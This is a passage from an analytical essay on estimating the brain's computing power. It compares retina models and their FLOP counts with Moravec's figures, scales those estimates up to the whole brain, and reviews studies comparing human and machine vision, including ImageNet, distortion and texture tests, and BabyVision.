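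- The retina anticipates motion. Its receptors are slow, so its signals ought to lag behind a moving object, but some ganglion cells fire near the object's leading edge.
- It responds to a missing stimulus. After a regular series of flashes, some cells signal that the next flash has failed to arrive.
- It adapts to the light level, which varies about a billionfold over a day, while a spiking neuron can signal only about a hundredfold range.
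- It helps to suppress vision during saccades, the quick jumps of the eye that sweep the image across the retina for tens of milliseconds.

The retina doesn't seem to use a separate program for each of these omitted computations, so including them may not add much compute. Meister argues that one fairly simple model, with different settings, explains most of what the 40 or so types of ganglion cell do.

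The model starts with the bipolar cells, which carry signals from the receptors to the ganglion cells. A bipolar cell at position x adds up the recent light S around it, using a filter K that gives each place and moment a weight. Leaving out the labels for different cell types, and writing the sum over places and moments as Σ, its signal is

B(x, t) = Σ K(x′ − x, t′ − t) S(x′, t′).

A ganglion cell then adds up the signals of many bipolar cells, with weights w:

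G(x, t) = Σ w(x′ − x) N(B(x′, t)).

The function N typically removes negative values. Without it, the two steps would amount to a single weighted sum of the light, and the ganglion cell could do little more than blur or sharpen the image. N lets the cell detect, for example, a change in a pattern whose total brightness stays the same. When the light in the cell's patch is rearranged, some bipolar signals rise and others fall. N passes on only the rises, so the falls don't cancel them and the ganglion cell fires.

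Other abilities come from adding amacrine cells, which carry inhibition sideways through the retina. A ganglion cell that receives delayed inhibition from one side responds more to movement in one direction than the other. Suitable connections from bipolar and amacrine cells also explain the anticipation of motion. Similarly, *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes an analysis of an artificial network in which the response to missing flashes emerged from simpler computations.

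Light adaptation probably adds little compute. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three variables gets adaptation about 80% right. So Moravec's omissions don't by themselves show that his figure is thousands of times too low. But his allowance of 100 instructions per detection could still be much too small for the filters a real ganglion cell depends on.

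### Networks that predict ganglion-cell firing

To try to meet the signal standard, some neuroscientists show natural images or films to an isolated retina, record the spikes of its ganglion cells, and train a neural network to predict the cells' firing from the same input. Stephen Baccus's group at Stanford described an early version of this method in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017).

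Carlsmith uses a three-layer convolutional network the group published in 2019, trained on salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the recorded responses. A retina's responses vary even when it sees the same images again, so the responses to repeated showings had a correlation of about 0.8 with each other. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), Baccus said that the group's models reach about 85–90% of the correlation between repeated responses.

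The same notes give the network's design, so we can follow the cost step by step. The input is a patch of 50 by 50 pixels at 40 moments, spaced 10 milliseconds apart. For each new moment, the network does the following work to predict the firing of one ganglion cell:

- Layer 1 applies eight filters at 36 × 36 positions. Each filter covers 15 × 15 pixels at all 40 moments, or 9,000 numbers, which takes about 18,000 FLOP. The layer needs 187 million FLOP in total.
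- Layer 2 applies eight more filters at 26 × 26 positions and needs 10.5 million FLOP.
- Layer 3 combines the results into one cell's firing rate and needs about 11,000 FLOP.

The total is about 197 million FLOP for each 10-millisecond step, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

The compute estimate for a whole retina depends on how many ganglion cells share the network's first two layers. If the network predicts only one cell, it needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for that cell. Baccus could easily imagine using it for 2,500 cells, one for each input pixel. Only the last layer, which uses little compute, would grow, so the total would rise to 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10⁷ per cell. Carlsmith chose the 10⁷ figure, without much confidence, and multiplied it by a million ganglion cells to get 10¹³ FLOP/s for the retina.

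We can check this by applying the same filters across a one-megapixel image and feeding the result to a million ganglion cells. Layer 1 needs 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the other layers bring the total to 1.7 × 10¹³. Using the retina's 5 million cones as the input instead of a million pixels would raise the total to about 8 × 10¹³. Carlsmith's choice is therefore reasonable if one set of filters can serve the whole retina. But ganglion cells near the fovea cover smaller patches than those further out, and the human retina has about 20 types of ganglion cell, so eight shared filters are unlikely to be enough.

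Carlsmith's other example is a two-layer recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. Batty and colleagues trained it on primate retinas in 2017, and it captured about 80% of the explainable variation in firing. Carlsmith estimates that it needs about 10⁵ FLOP per 0.83-millisecond step, or 10⁸ FLOP/s. He assigns all of this to one cell, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina. This may be too high, because the network's layers were shared between cells.

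### From the retina to the brain

Carlsmith scales all three retina estimates up to the brain, using the ratio of brain to retina on several measures of size.

| Measure | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec (calculations/s) | From the convolutional network (FLOP/s) | From the recurrent network (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³–10⁵ | 4 × 10¹²–10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶–10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷–10¹⁹ |
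| Neurons | 10³–10⁴ | 10¹²–10¹³ | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵–10⁶ | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹–10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Scaling up Moravec's figure gives 10¹²–10¹⁵ for the brain, and scaling up the two networks gives 10¹⁶–10²⁰. The measure of size used can change the answer by a factor of a thousand, but the choice between reproducing Moravec's tasks and reproducing the networks' signals changes it by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

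The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. Baccus pointed out that a cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs and that cortical areas send one another a lot of feedback, whereas signals in the retina mostly flow one way. Feedback might make the exact timing of spikes more important, in which case a model that averages over 10 milliseconds would be too coarse. The retina also learns less than other neural tissue. Moravec, however, thought the retina does more computation for its size than the rest of the brain, since evolution has had strong reasons to pack as much computation into it as possible.

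The experts Carlsmith interviewed were fairly open to scaling up from the retina. Asked whether cortical neurons would need similar compute, Baccus answered "maybe". Meister was sympathetic to using the retina for an upper limit, but the calculation he thought roughly right multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes reach them, which is a form of the mechanistic method. His support is therefore not evidence that he would accept estimates of 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

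### Why the two estimates are so far apart

When its computation is divided among 2,500 cells, the convolutional network uses about 90,000 FLOP per cell per step and runs 100 steps a second. Moravec allowed 100 instructions per cell per step and ten steps a second. The network therefore runs 10 times as many steps a second and does about 900 times as much work per cell in each step.

Part of that extra work is probably necessary. Moravec's program only has to find an edge, while the network has to predict how strongly a particular cell will fire, which depends on what happened over the previous 400 milliseconds. But some of the work probably comes from the way the network is built. If a filter had the same spatial pattern at all 40 moments, a program could calculate the spatial sum once for each new frame and combine 40 stored sums, which would take 530 FLOP instead of 18,000. A filter whose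 pattern changed over time would need several spatial sums for each frame, so the saving would be smaller.

Carlsmith suspected that the networks were larger than they needed to be, partly because researchers had not yet shown how large a network has to be for a given accuracy. He also found it surprising that the functions Moravec left out would raise the compute needed by four or five orders of magnitude, especially since the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter expected Moravec's robot vision figures to be accurate.

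Carlsmith also compares the retinal network with EfficientNet-B2, which needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten colour pictures a second, each of about 50,000 pixels. The retinal network uses twice as much compute on a greyscale patch of 2,500 pixels. The classifier presumably does some of the retina's work, such as finding edges, as well as much that the retina doesn't do. But the retinal network runs ten times as often, so per pixel and per frame it uses only about four times as much compute as the classifier.

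A simpler model can come close to the networks' accuracy. Carlsmith cites a 2016 talk in which Meister presented a model that filters the light and then applies a simple nonlinear function. On a natural film, its predictions had a correlation of 80% with the real response, compared with 85–90% between repeated responses. Carlsmith was unsure of the experimental details, so the result doesn't show that the simple model would do as well on the recordings used to test the networks.

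Counting synapses gives another figure for the retina. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Rahul Sarpeshkar of at least 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, based on one multiplication at each of about a billion synapses 12 times a second. Allowing a multiplication and an addition 100 times a second gives 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, about a fiftieth of the convolutional network's 10¹³. Baccus thought that one filter and threshold for each cell would be about the right level of detail for a model of the whole retina, which suggests that such a model could need roughly this much compute. Nobody has shown that a model using so little compute would predict the signals well enough.

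Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) attributes a similar gap to redundancy. It compares Moravec's 10¹⁴ for the brain with 10¹⁷ from a count of neurons and synapses. If many neurons do the same thing, a program could replace a group of a thousand with something that needs much less compute. The retina's output gives little support for this explanation. Meister notes that the patches covered by ganglion cells of the same type barely overlap, so a million fibres carry different signals. Some of the thousandfold difference may instead reflect how little Moravec's program had to reproduce.

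### How close the models are

In 2020 Baccus thought full models of the retina's responses to natural scenes were in sight, and that a fairly small network would probably be enough. E.J. Chichilnisky, who works on artificial retinas at Stanford, was more cautious. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020), he said the field was "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code, though the end might be in sight. His lab had recorded about 500,000 ganglion cells and 50 billion spikes, but he thought even this might not be enough, because nobody can test every possible image.

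Baccus's group had hardly tested the networks on dim light or on rapid changes between bright and dim light. It had also not yet checked whether they reproduced the correlations between different cells' firing, which most researchers think carry information.

A high overall score can also hide an important failure. Baccus gave the example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. The error might barely affect the correlation between the model and the retina, but it would endanger an animal that relied on the model.

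Later work has dealt with some of these gaps. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* extends the three-layer network to include the correlated noise in a population of cells. It reports that the network, trained only on natural scenes, reproduces several kinds of motion processing and adaptation. The activity of the network's internal units also correlates with recordings from the retina's intermediate cells that it was not trained on. The network therefore seems to reproduce some of the retina's method as well as its output, which makes it more likely to work on new images.

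Researchers still disagree about how complicated a model has to be. Meister thinks the simple model explains most phenomena of interest, although he accepts that natural scenes with large changes in brightness may require an additional adjustment of sensitivity. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review of modelling work, puts more weight on predicting responses to moving natural scenes, and says that this seems to require at least three layers. Deep networks give the best predictions so far, but they are harder to understand. Their design is also still improving. *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025) reports better predictions from a modified form of convolution. The operation counts from 2017 and 2019 therefore describe particular designs, and we shouldn't treat them as settled requirements.

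A general-purpose network that successfully approximates the retina might need far more operations than a model built from the retina's actual mechanisms. Chichilnisky compared this to approximating cos(x) with a polynomial of many terms, when using the cosine itself is much simpler. Baccus expected that adding some of the retina's mechanisms would simplify his own networks.

### Reproducing single cells

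Estimates can rise much further under the mechanism standard. Carlsmith discusses a 2020 study in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one cortical neuron receiving random inputs. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each to predict the simulated cell's voltage and spikes to the millisecond.

The cell has 1,278 synaptic inputs, and each of the first layer's 128 channels applies a weight to every input at each of 35 time steps. That layer therefore needs 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiplications, and the other six layers together need about 3.4 million. Counting additions and repeating the work every millisecond gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, twice what EfficientNet-B2 needs to classify ten pictures a second. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

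Most of the difficulty came from the currents through one type of receptor, called NMDA. When the researchers removed these currents, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. They regarded the size of the larger network as an upper bound and thought a smaller one might well do the same job.

Other evidence suggests that a neuron's branches, its dendrites, can be modelled with much less compute. Carlsmith works through a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and he allows 10 more for a nonlinear function at the end, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs first go through ten dendritic branches, each with its own nonlinear function, the total is only 1,120. Meister said that two simple units, one for the cell body and one for the upper dendrites, capture this kind of cortical neuron fairly well. Baccus remembered an estimate of about five units per neuron.

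We also can't infer what a cell can do from how much compute it takes to predict the cell. As Carlsmith points out, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing a real neuron's abilities directly by training it on a task their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a lot of computation. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that it would work.

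The compute needed to simulate a system can also greatly overstate the compute the system performs, just as counting transistors gave a figure about 200,000 times too high for the V100 chip. Carlsmith cites a transistor-level simulation of the 6502, an old microprocessor that originally ran at about 1 MHz. The simulated chip reached only 1 kHz on a computer running at about 1 GHz, a speed about a million times lower than the computer's own. We can't apply either factor to the brain, because nobody knows which details of a neuron matter in the way that a chip's logic does.

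### Which standard a claim about perception needs

If the claim is only that a computer could see as well as a person, the task standard is enough. The computer can use any method, as long as the tests include everything we mean by seeing. A claim about how people see also needs evidence about internal workings, because two systems can give the same answers by different methods.

The functional method falls in between. The model can compute in any way, but under the coverage premise it has to do nearly everything useful that the tissue does. For the retina, detecting edges and motion isn't enough. Matching all the output signals would be enough, since the brain gets nothing else from the eye, but it may be more than necessary. Meister estimates that the cones can carry about 10⁹ bits a second, while perception extracts about 10. The rest of the visual system must therefore discard most of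 the detail in the retina's signals. But it doesn't always discard the same detail, so a model can't safely leave out detail just because one task doesn't use it.

An artificial retina could show which errors matter. If people with an implant saw normally, its signals would be good enough even if they differed from a healthy retina's. In 2019 Meister said that people with existing implants were functionally blind, but he blamed the electrodes, which stimulate many nerve fibres at once, rather than a lack of computation. So we can learn little from the failure of these implants about how much compute the retina needs.

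Even the signal standard is hard to apply to most of the cortex. Researchers can list the retina's inputs and outputs, but they don't know which features of the spikes deeper in the brain matter. An estimate based on a cortical area therefore usually has to rely on tasks and a judgement of how much of the area's function those tasks cover.

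## Do image models do the work of the visual cortex?

Drexler, Carlsmith and Zarncke all start from the task of naming the object in a photograph. Image models do this about as well as people by the usual score. We still need to know whether that score compares models and people fairly, and how much of the visual cortex's work is naming objects.

### How people score on ImageNet

The human score of 94.9% that Carlsmith uses comes from one person. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), this annotator learned to recognise a large portion of the 1,000 categories, then labelled 1,500 test pictures and got 5.1% wrong. A second annotator, who labelled only 258 pictures, got 12.0% wrong.

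Even on this test, the person and the model had similar scores but made mostly different mistakes. GoogLeNet, the winning classifier of 2014, got about 6.8% of the same 1,500 pictures wrong, less than two percentage points more than the person. Both missed 30 of the pictures, but the person missed about 46 that GoogLeNet got right, and GoogLeNet missed about 72 that the person got right.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) that allowing five guesses can be too lenient. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program that can't tell them apart can name all five and be marked correct on every turtle picture. Allowing one guess is too strict, because many photographs show objects from several categories, and a program that answers "laptop" for a picture labelled "desk" may be right but marked wrong.

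They therefore set up a new test, using ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a newer set that some of them had collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. Three of the team checked 182,597 answers from 72 models for about 40,000 pictures, and accepted every answer that fitted the picture. About 18% of the ImageNet pictures had more than one correct label. Five of the team then practised the finer distinctions, including 118 breeds of dog, and labelled 2,000 pictures over 28 days. While labelling, they could consult 100 example pictures for each category and a guide they had written.

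The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the five people and for the best model, a large network trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

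The model scored roughly as well as the people on the original pictures. On ImageNetV2 it lost about six points, while no person's score changed by more than one point. All five people beat the model on inanimate objects in both sets. They were weakest on animals. Of the ten pictures that all five got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Of the 27 pictures that all 72 models got wrong, 19 showed objects. Telling dog breeds apart takes expertise as well as eyesight, so the objects are probably the fairer test of vision.

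The labellers spent a median of 26 seconds on each picture and up to 40 minutes on some, whereas the functional estimates assume ten pictures a second. A classifier that needs 10⁹ FLOP per picture would need only about 4 × 10⁷ FLOP/s to match the labellers' median speed, 260 times less than the usual 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. This lower figure would be a poor measure of the visual cortex, since the labellers must have spent much of the 26 seconds remembering and looking things up. But it shows that the accuracy and speed used in a functional estimate should come from the same experiment.

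Some later models have outscored people on ImageNet. In a talk, Serre (2025), *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures*, described a rough count by one of his students, who compared 367 models with the human results of Shankar and colleagues. About 14% of the models scored within the human range and another 4% scored above it.

### Distortion, texture and shape

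Tests with brief glances are closer to what the functional estimates assume. A group at the University of Tübingen has run several using much the same procedure. A person sees a picture for 200 or 300 milliseconds, followed at once by a patch of noise, which limits the brain's further processing of the picture. The person then picks one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. The networks get the same pictures, and the researchers convert the networks' answers to the same categories.

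*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) used this procedure to compare people with three well-known networks on twelve kinds of altered picture. The networks recognised pictures with altered colours about as well as people did. People did better on all the other alterations, and much better when the picture was blurred, rotated or noisy. With strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle.

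Training on noisy pictures helped, but only with the same kind of noise. A network trained on pictures with uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, recognised such pictures better than people did. Another network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing when the noise was uniform, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

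Image classifiers can rely on texture where people rely on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, chose it only 22.1% of the time, and three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

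Networks can do well on ImageNet by relying on texture rather than shape. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of the pictures. Researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which removes the original textures and mostly keeps the shapes. When the small-patch network was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, its score was only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them classified images by shape 81% of the time.

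By 2021 the best models had largely caught up with people in accuracy. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models beat people on 12 of the sets. People were still better at sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and pictures whose shape and texture disagreed. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and might have done better on the 12 sets where models won if they had had longer to look.

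The biggest improvement came from more training data. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training pictures, while the strongest models were trained on 14 million to 940 million. These results bear on r, the factor by which a model's inference compute must rise before it matches a person. Carlsmith set r at 10 to 1,000. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures uses the same number of operations per picture as the original, and the two models trained on 940 million pictures also had standard designs. In these cases the developers put more resources into training without increasing inference compute. For robustness to distortion, r may therefore be much closer to 1 than Carlsmith's larger values are.

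### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Two observers can get the same number of pictures right by quite different methods. If their methods are alike, they should at least tend to fail on the same pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with a score that allows for coincidence. Suppose that the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂. If their mistakes are unrelated, the fraction of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong should be

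c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If the fraction actually observed is c_obs, the error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

It equals 0 when the observers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same pictures.

On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. If two observers each missed 20 pictures out of 100, they would both miss 4 of the same pictures by chance. A κ of 0.331 would mean about 9 shared misses, and a κ of 0.068 about 5.

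A more brain-like design did not make the model behave more like people. CORnet-S, a network built to resemble the ventral stream, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so it behaved much more like another classifier than like a person.

In the 2021 tests, more accurate models made mistakes more like people's on the five image sets where people were still ahead. On sketches, the mistakes of a few models trained on very large datasets matched a person's almost as closely as two people's mistakes match each other. On the 12 sets where models had overtaken people, the more accurate models' mistakes were no more human-like. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar pictures may all learn the same shortcuts, which would explain why networks with very different designs fail on the same pictures.

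Serre's group compared which parts of a picture matter to people and to networks. About 12,000 people played an online game in which they painted the parts that would best help a partner recognise the object. They tended to choose eyes, noses and wheels. In a separate experiment, people could classify briefly shown pictures from as little as 1–4% of the pixels, if those pixels came from the most-painted places. For the networks, the researchers calculated which pixels would most affect the answer if they changed slightly. These pixels were scattered, and many lay in the background. The two measures are not quite the same, since players chose what would help someone else, but their choices seem to identify parts that people need.

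The functional method isn't ruled out by models making different mistakes from people, because the task standard lets a model use any method that gets the right answers. But a network that relies on backgrounds and textures may be solving an easier problem than recognising objects, and its score may hold only for photographs like those in the test. These results also strengthen Carlsmith's worry about the horse and the wheelbarrow, because the less a model's method resembles the cortex's, the harder it is to say what fraction of the cortex's work the model does.

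### Tests that people find easy

Multimodal language models take in pictures as well as text and answer in words, so researchers can ask them about much more than an object's name. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 388 visual puzzles of the kind found in children's textbooks and developmental tests. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 14.2%.

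The gap varied a great deal between types of puzzle.

| Puzzle | Adults (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the blocks in a drawing of a 3D stack | 100 | 20.5 |
| Finding the same pattern | 80 | 26.5 |
| Solving a maze | 95 | 30 |
| Choosing how an object looks from another side | 93.8 | 66.7 |
| Following lines that cross | 100 | 83.3 |

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children from one school. Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, and most of the other models scored well below the three-year-olds. This comparison reflects models as of the end of 2025, and developers have since replaced the leading ones.

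The failures may come from how these systems use visual information. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models compress a picture into something like a verbal description, which loses the exact curve of a line or the outline of a shape. If so, drawing the answer instead of writing it should help. But in a related test of three models that produce images, the best solved only 18.3% of the puzzles, and none solved any of the mazes. These were different models on a somewhat different test, so the result doesn't settle whether the explanation is right.

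Larger models did only slightly better. Within Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, the version with 4 billion weights scored 14.6% and the version with 235 billion scored 22.2%. We can't tell from these results how much compute a model would need to match people on such puzzles. Better training might help more than size, as it did with distorted photographs.

The size of a gap between people and machines can also depend on which of them researchers used to choose the test images. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs until most people failed to recognise them. Around that point, a tiny loss of detail made people's accuracy fall by 0.71 on average, for example from 0.9 to about 0.2. Machine accuracy fell by only 0.14, which seemed to show that people depend on details that machines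 don't use. But the researchers had chosen the crops by testing people. With crops chosen by testing a machine, the machine's accuracy fell more steeply and people's fell only a little.

BabyVision has a similar bias, since its puzzles were chosen to be ones that young children can do. A test on dog breeds would favour the models. Still, an account of human vision has to include things that nearly every child can do, and many of these puzzles have little to do with naming objects. The models' failures are therefore evidence about how much of human vision they cover, as well as how closely they match human performance.

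### What the visual cortex does besides naming objects

Even a perfect classifier would leave out a good deal of what the visual cortex does with a scene:

- **Depth from two eyes.** The eyes are about six centimetres apart, so a nearby object falls on slightly different places in the two retinas. Cells in V1 combine signals from both eyes, and the size of the shift indicates how far away the object is. A single photograph contains no such shift.
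- **Figure and ground.** At each edge, the brain has to work out which side belongs to the object and which side is background that continues behind it.
- **Colour constancy.** A sheet of paper reflects yellowish light under a lamp and bluish light in the shade, but it looks white in both. The brain allows for the lighting, partly by comparing colours across the scene.
- **Combining views across eye movements.** The eyes jump several times a second, and only the fovea gives a sharp image. The brain assembles these glimpses into a scene that seems stable and detailed. A classifier gets a picture that is equally sharp everywhere.
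- **Guiding the hand.** To pick up a cup, a person needs its distance, size and tilt relative to the hand. Developers train a classifier to give the same label wherever the cup is, so the training gives it little reason to keep this information.
- **Attention.** Someone looking for their keys examines a table differently from someone looking for a pen, and neurons in the visual cortex respond differently to the same scene. A standard classifier handles a picture in the same way every time.

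Zarncke gives a similar list in *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, and adds that the cortex tracks how a scene changes over time. He realised this only after collecting most of his figures. He had started from the assumption that software already covered the functions of a whole brain region. He concluded that this was wrong because, in his judgement, no algorithm came close to people on these tasks, and he considered not publishing the estimate.

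The difference in input size, one item on Zarncke's list, is less of a problem than it looks. He compares the eye's 120 million rods with the roughly quarter of a million pixels that CoAtNet-7 takes in. But the cortex receives the signal through only about a million fibres from each eye, and a 512-by-512 colour picture contains about 790,000 numbers. Counting both eyes, the cortex has only two or three times as many input lines as the model has input numbers.

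Nor does the length of the list tell us how much compute the missing tasks need. Consider a crude way to find depth from two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. For each pixel in the left picture, a program takes the surrounding 7-by-7 patch and compares it with patches at 32 different positions in the right picture. Each comparison multiplies 49 pairs of numbers and adds up the products, which takes about 98 FLOP. The total is

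50,176 × 32 × 98 ≈ 157 million FLOP,

or about a sixth of what EfficientNet-B2 needs to classify one picture. Human depth perception copes with blank walls, reflections and hidden surfaces that would defeat this program, so it may need much more. But adding a function to the list doesn't necessarily add another classifier's worth of compute.

### How much of V1's activity a classifier explains

Recordings from neurons give another way to estimate coverage. Carlsmith's figure of 7% comes from a study of monkeys in which only about half of the V1 neurons responded consistently enough to analyse. In those neurons, the networks accounted for 14% of the variation in activity. Another 14% depended on the picture in ways the networks missed, and the researchers could not detect any link between the picture and the remaining 72%.

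Our estimate of k, the fraction of the region's work that the model does, depends mostly on what makes up that 72%. Some of it may be random noise, which a computer wouldn't need to reproduce, and some may reflect attention or what the animal is doing. In mice, for example, V1 activity changes when the animal runs. If such changes help the animal see or act, they are part of V1's work, but a model that receives only a picture can't reproduce them.

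If only the activity that depends on the picture counts as work, the networks cover about half of it, and k is 0.5. If all the activity of the consistent neurons counts, k is 0.14. If the other half of the neurons also count, and the networks explain none of their activity, k falls to Carlsmith's 0.07. Dividing Zarncke's estimate of 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by these values gives a range of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Even this range relies on a loose analogy between predicting a share of a neuron's activity and doing that share of its work.

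### If classification is a tenth of the work

A more optimistic view is that classification uses roughly 10% of the brain's vision neurons, and that models' performance on other visual tasks tends to follow their performance on classification. On this view, we can estimate the visual cortex's compute by multiplying a good classifier's compute by ten, even before any model does everything the visual cortex does, because we can expect models for the remaining tasks to be about as demanding.

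The 10% figure is a rough judgement. It matches the fraction in Carlsmith's low estimate, but Drexler assigned only about 1% of the visual cortex to the same kind of task. Using Drexler's figure instead would change the answer by a factor of ten.

Models have improved at many visual tasks over the years, but a model's classification score is also an unreliable guide to how well it does other tasks. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 only on their repainted pictures, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60%, compared with 76% for the standard version. A system that used the network to locate objects in photographs did almost equally well with either version, scoring 70.6 and 70.7 out of 100 on a standard scale. Training on both kinds of picture, and then on ordinary ones again, raised the location score to 75.1 but left classification accuracy close to the standard version's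 76%. BabyVision shows a larger mismatch, between models' strong results on many difficult visual questions and their failures on children's puzzles.

Suppose that the 10% is right anyway. At ten pictures a second, CoAtNet-7 needs 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If the whole visual cortex is 10% of the brain and the model did all of its work, the brain would need

2.6 × 10¹³ / 0.1 = 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

If the model does only a tenth of the region's work, the visual cortex alone needs 2.6 × 10¹⁴, and the brain needs ten times that:

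2.6 × 10¹³ / (0.1 × 0.1) = 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

This correction is right if classification, including any early processing it shares with other tasks, accounts for a tenth of the region's computation. It is too large if the tenth means only that classification is one of ten tasks, and those tasks share their early processing. For example, edges detected once can help with naming an object, judging its distance and reaching for it.

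Let s be the fraction of the classifier's compute used in such shared stages. If each of the ten tasks would take as much compute as classification when run alone, the region needs s + 10(1 − s) times the classifier's compute.

| Shared fraction s | Multiple of the classifier's compute | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ |

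Artificial networks can share much of their computation across outputs and tasks. Baccus's retinal network needs only about 14% more compute to predict the responses of 2,500 ganglion cells than to predict the response of one. The object-locating system that Geirhos and colleagues tested also reuses a classifier's layers. In the brain, V1 supplies both the ventral and dorsal streams, so at least some early processing serves several purposes. Nobody knows the value of s for the visual cortex.

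The correction could also be too small. Locating several objects in a picture can take far more compute than naming one, and if the visual cortex's other jobs are equally demanding, counting each as one more classifier understates the total. But a network trained only to name objects may also compute other things, such as how far away they are. If so, it covers more of the region's work, and k should be higher.

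## Depth and other scene structure that vision models learn without being asked

A classifier may do more of the visual cortex's work than assigning labels. To recognise a dog half hidden behind a fence, for example, a network might do best to separate the dog's edges from the fence's. If a model already computes depth, surfaces and object boundaries while producing a label, the compute needed to run it includes the compute for those tasks.

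The claim that a network maps the scene needs evidence, because a network can name many objects without doing so, as the network limited to tiny patches did. Latent structure means the properties of a scene that a model represents internally, though no one trained it to output them. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small model trained to read a property out of another model's internal activity.

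### How a probe reads depth

To find out whether an image model represents depth, researchers typically do the following:

1. They freeze the model, so that its weights can no longer change.
2. They run it on pictures whose depth they know and record the activity of one layer. At each position in the picture, the layer has a list of numbers, called activations.
3. They train a readout that turns the activations at each position into a depth. Only the readout's weights change.
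4. They run the model and the readout on new pictures and measure how far the predicted depths are from the true ones.

The simplest readout is linear, which means that it is a weighted sum. If the layer has c activations a₁ to a_c at position p, the predicted depth is

d(p) = w₁a₁(p) + w₂a₂(p) + … + w_c a_c(p).

The weights w are the same at every position. A layer usually has fewer positions than the picture has pixels, so the program enlarges the depth map to the picture's size.

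A linear readout can do very little by itself. Given only the three colour values of one pixel, it could not distinguish a white wall two metres away from one five metres away, whatever its weights. So when a weighted sum of activations gives the right depth, the model has probably already done most of the computation needed to estimate it. But a layer may have more than a thousand activations at each position, and with that many inputs, some weighted sum may fit the depths by chance.

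One check is to repeat the procedure on an untrained network with the same design but random weights. The readout's score on that network can't come from anything the network has learned.

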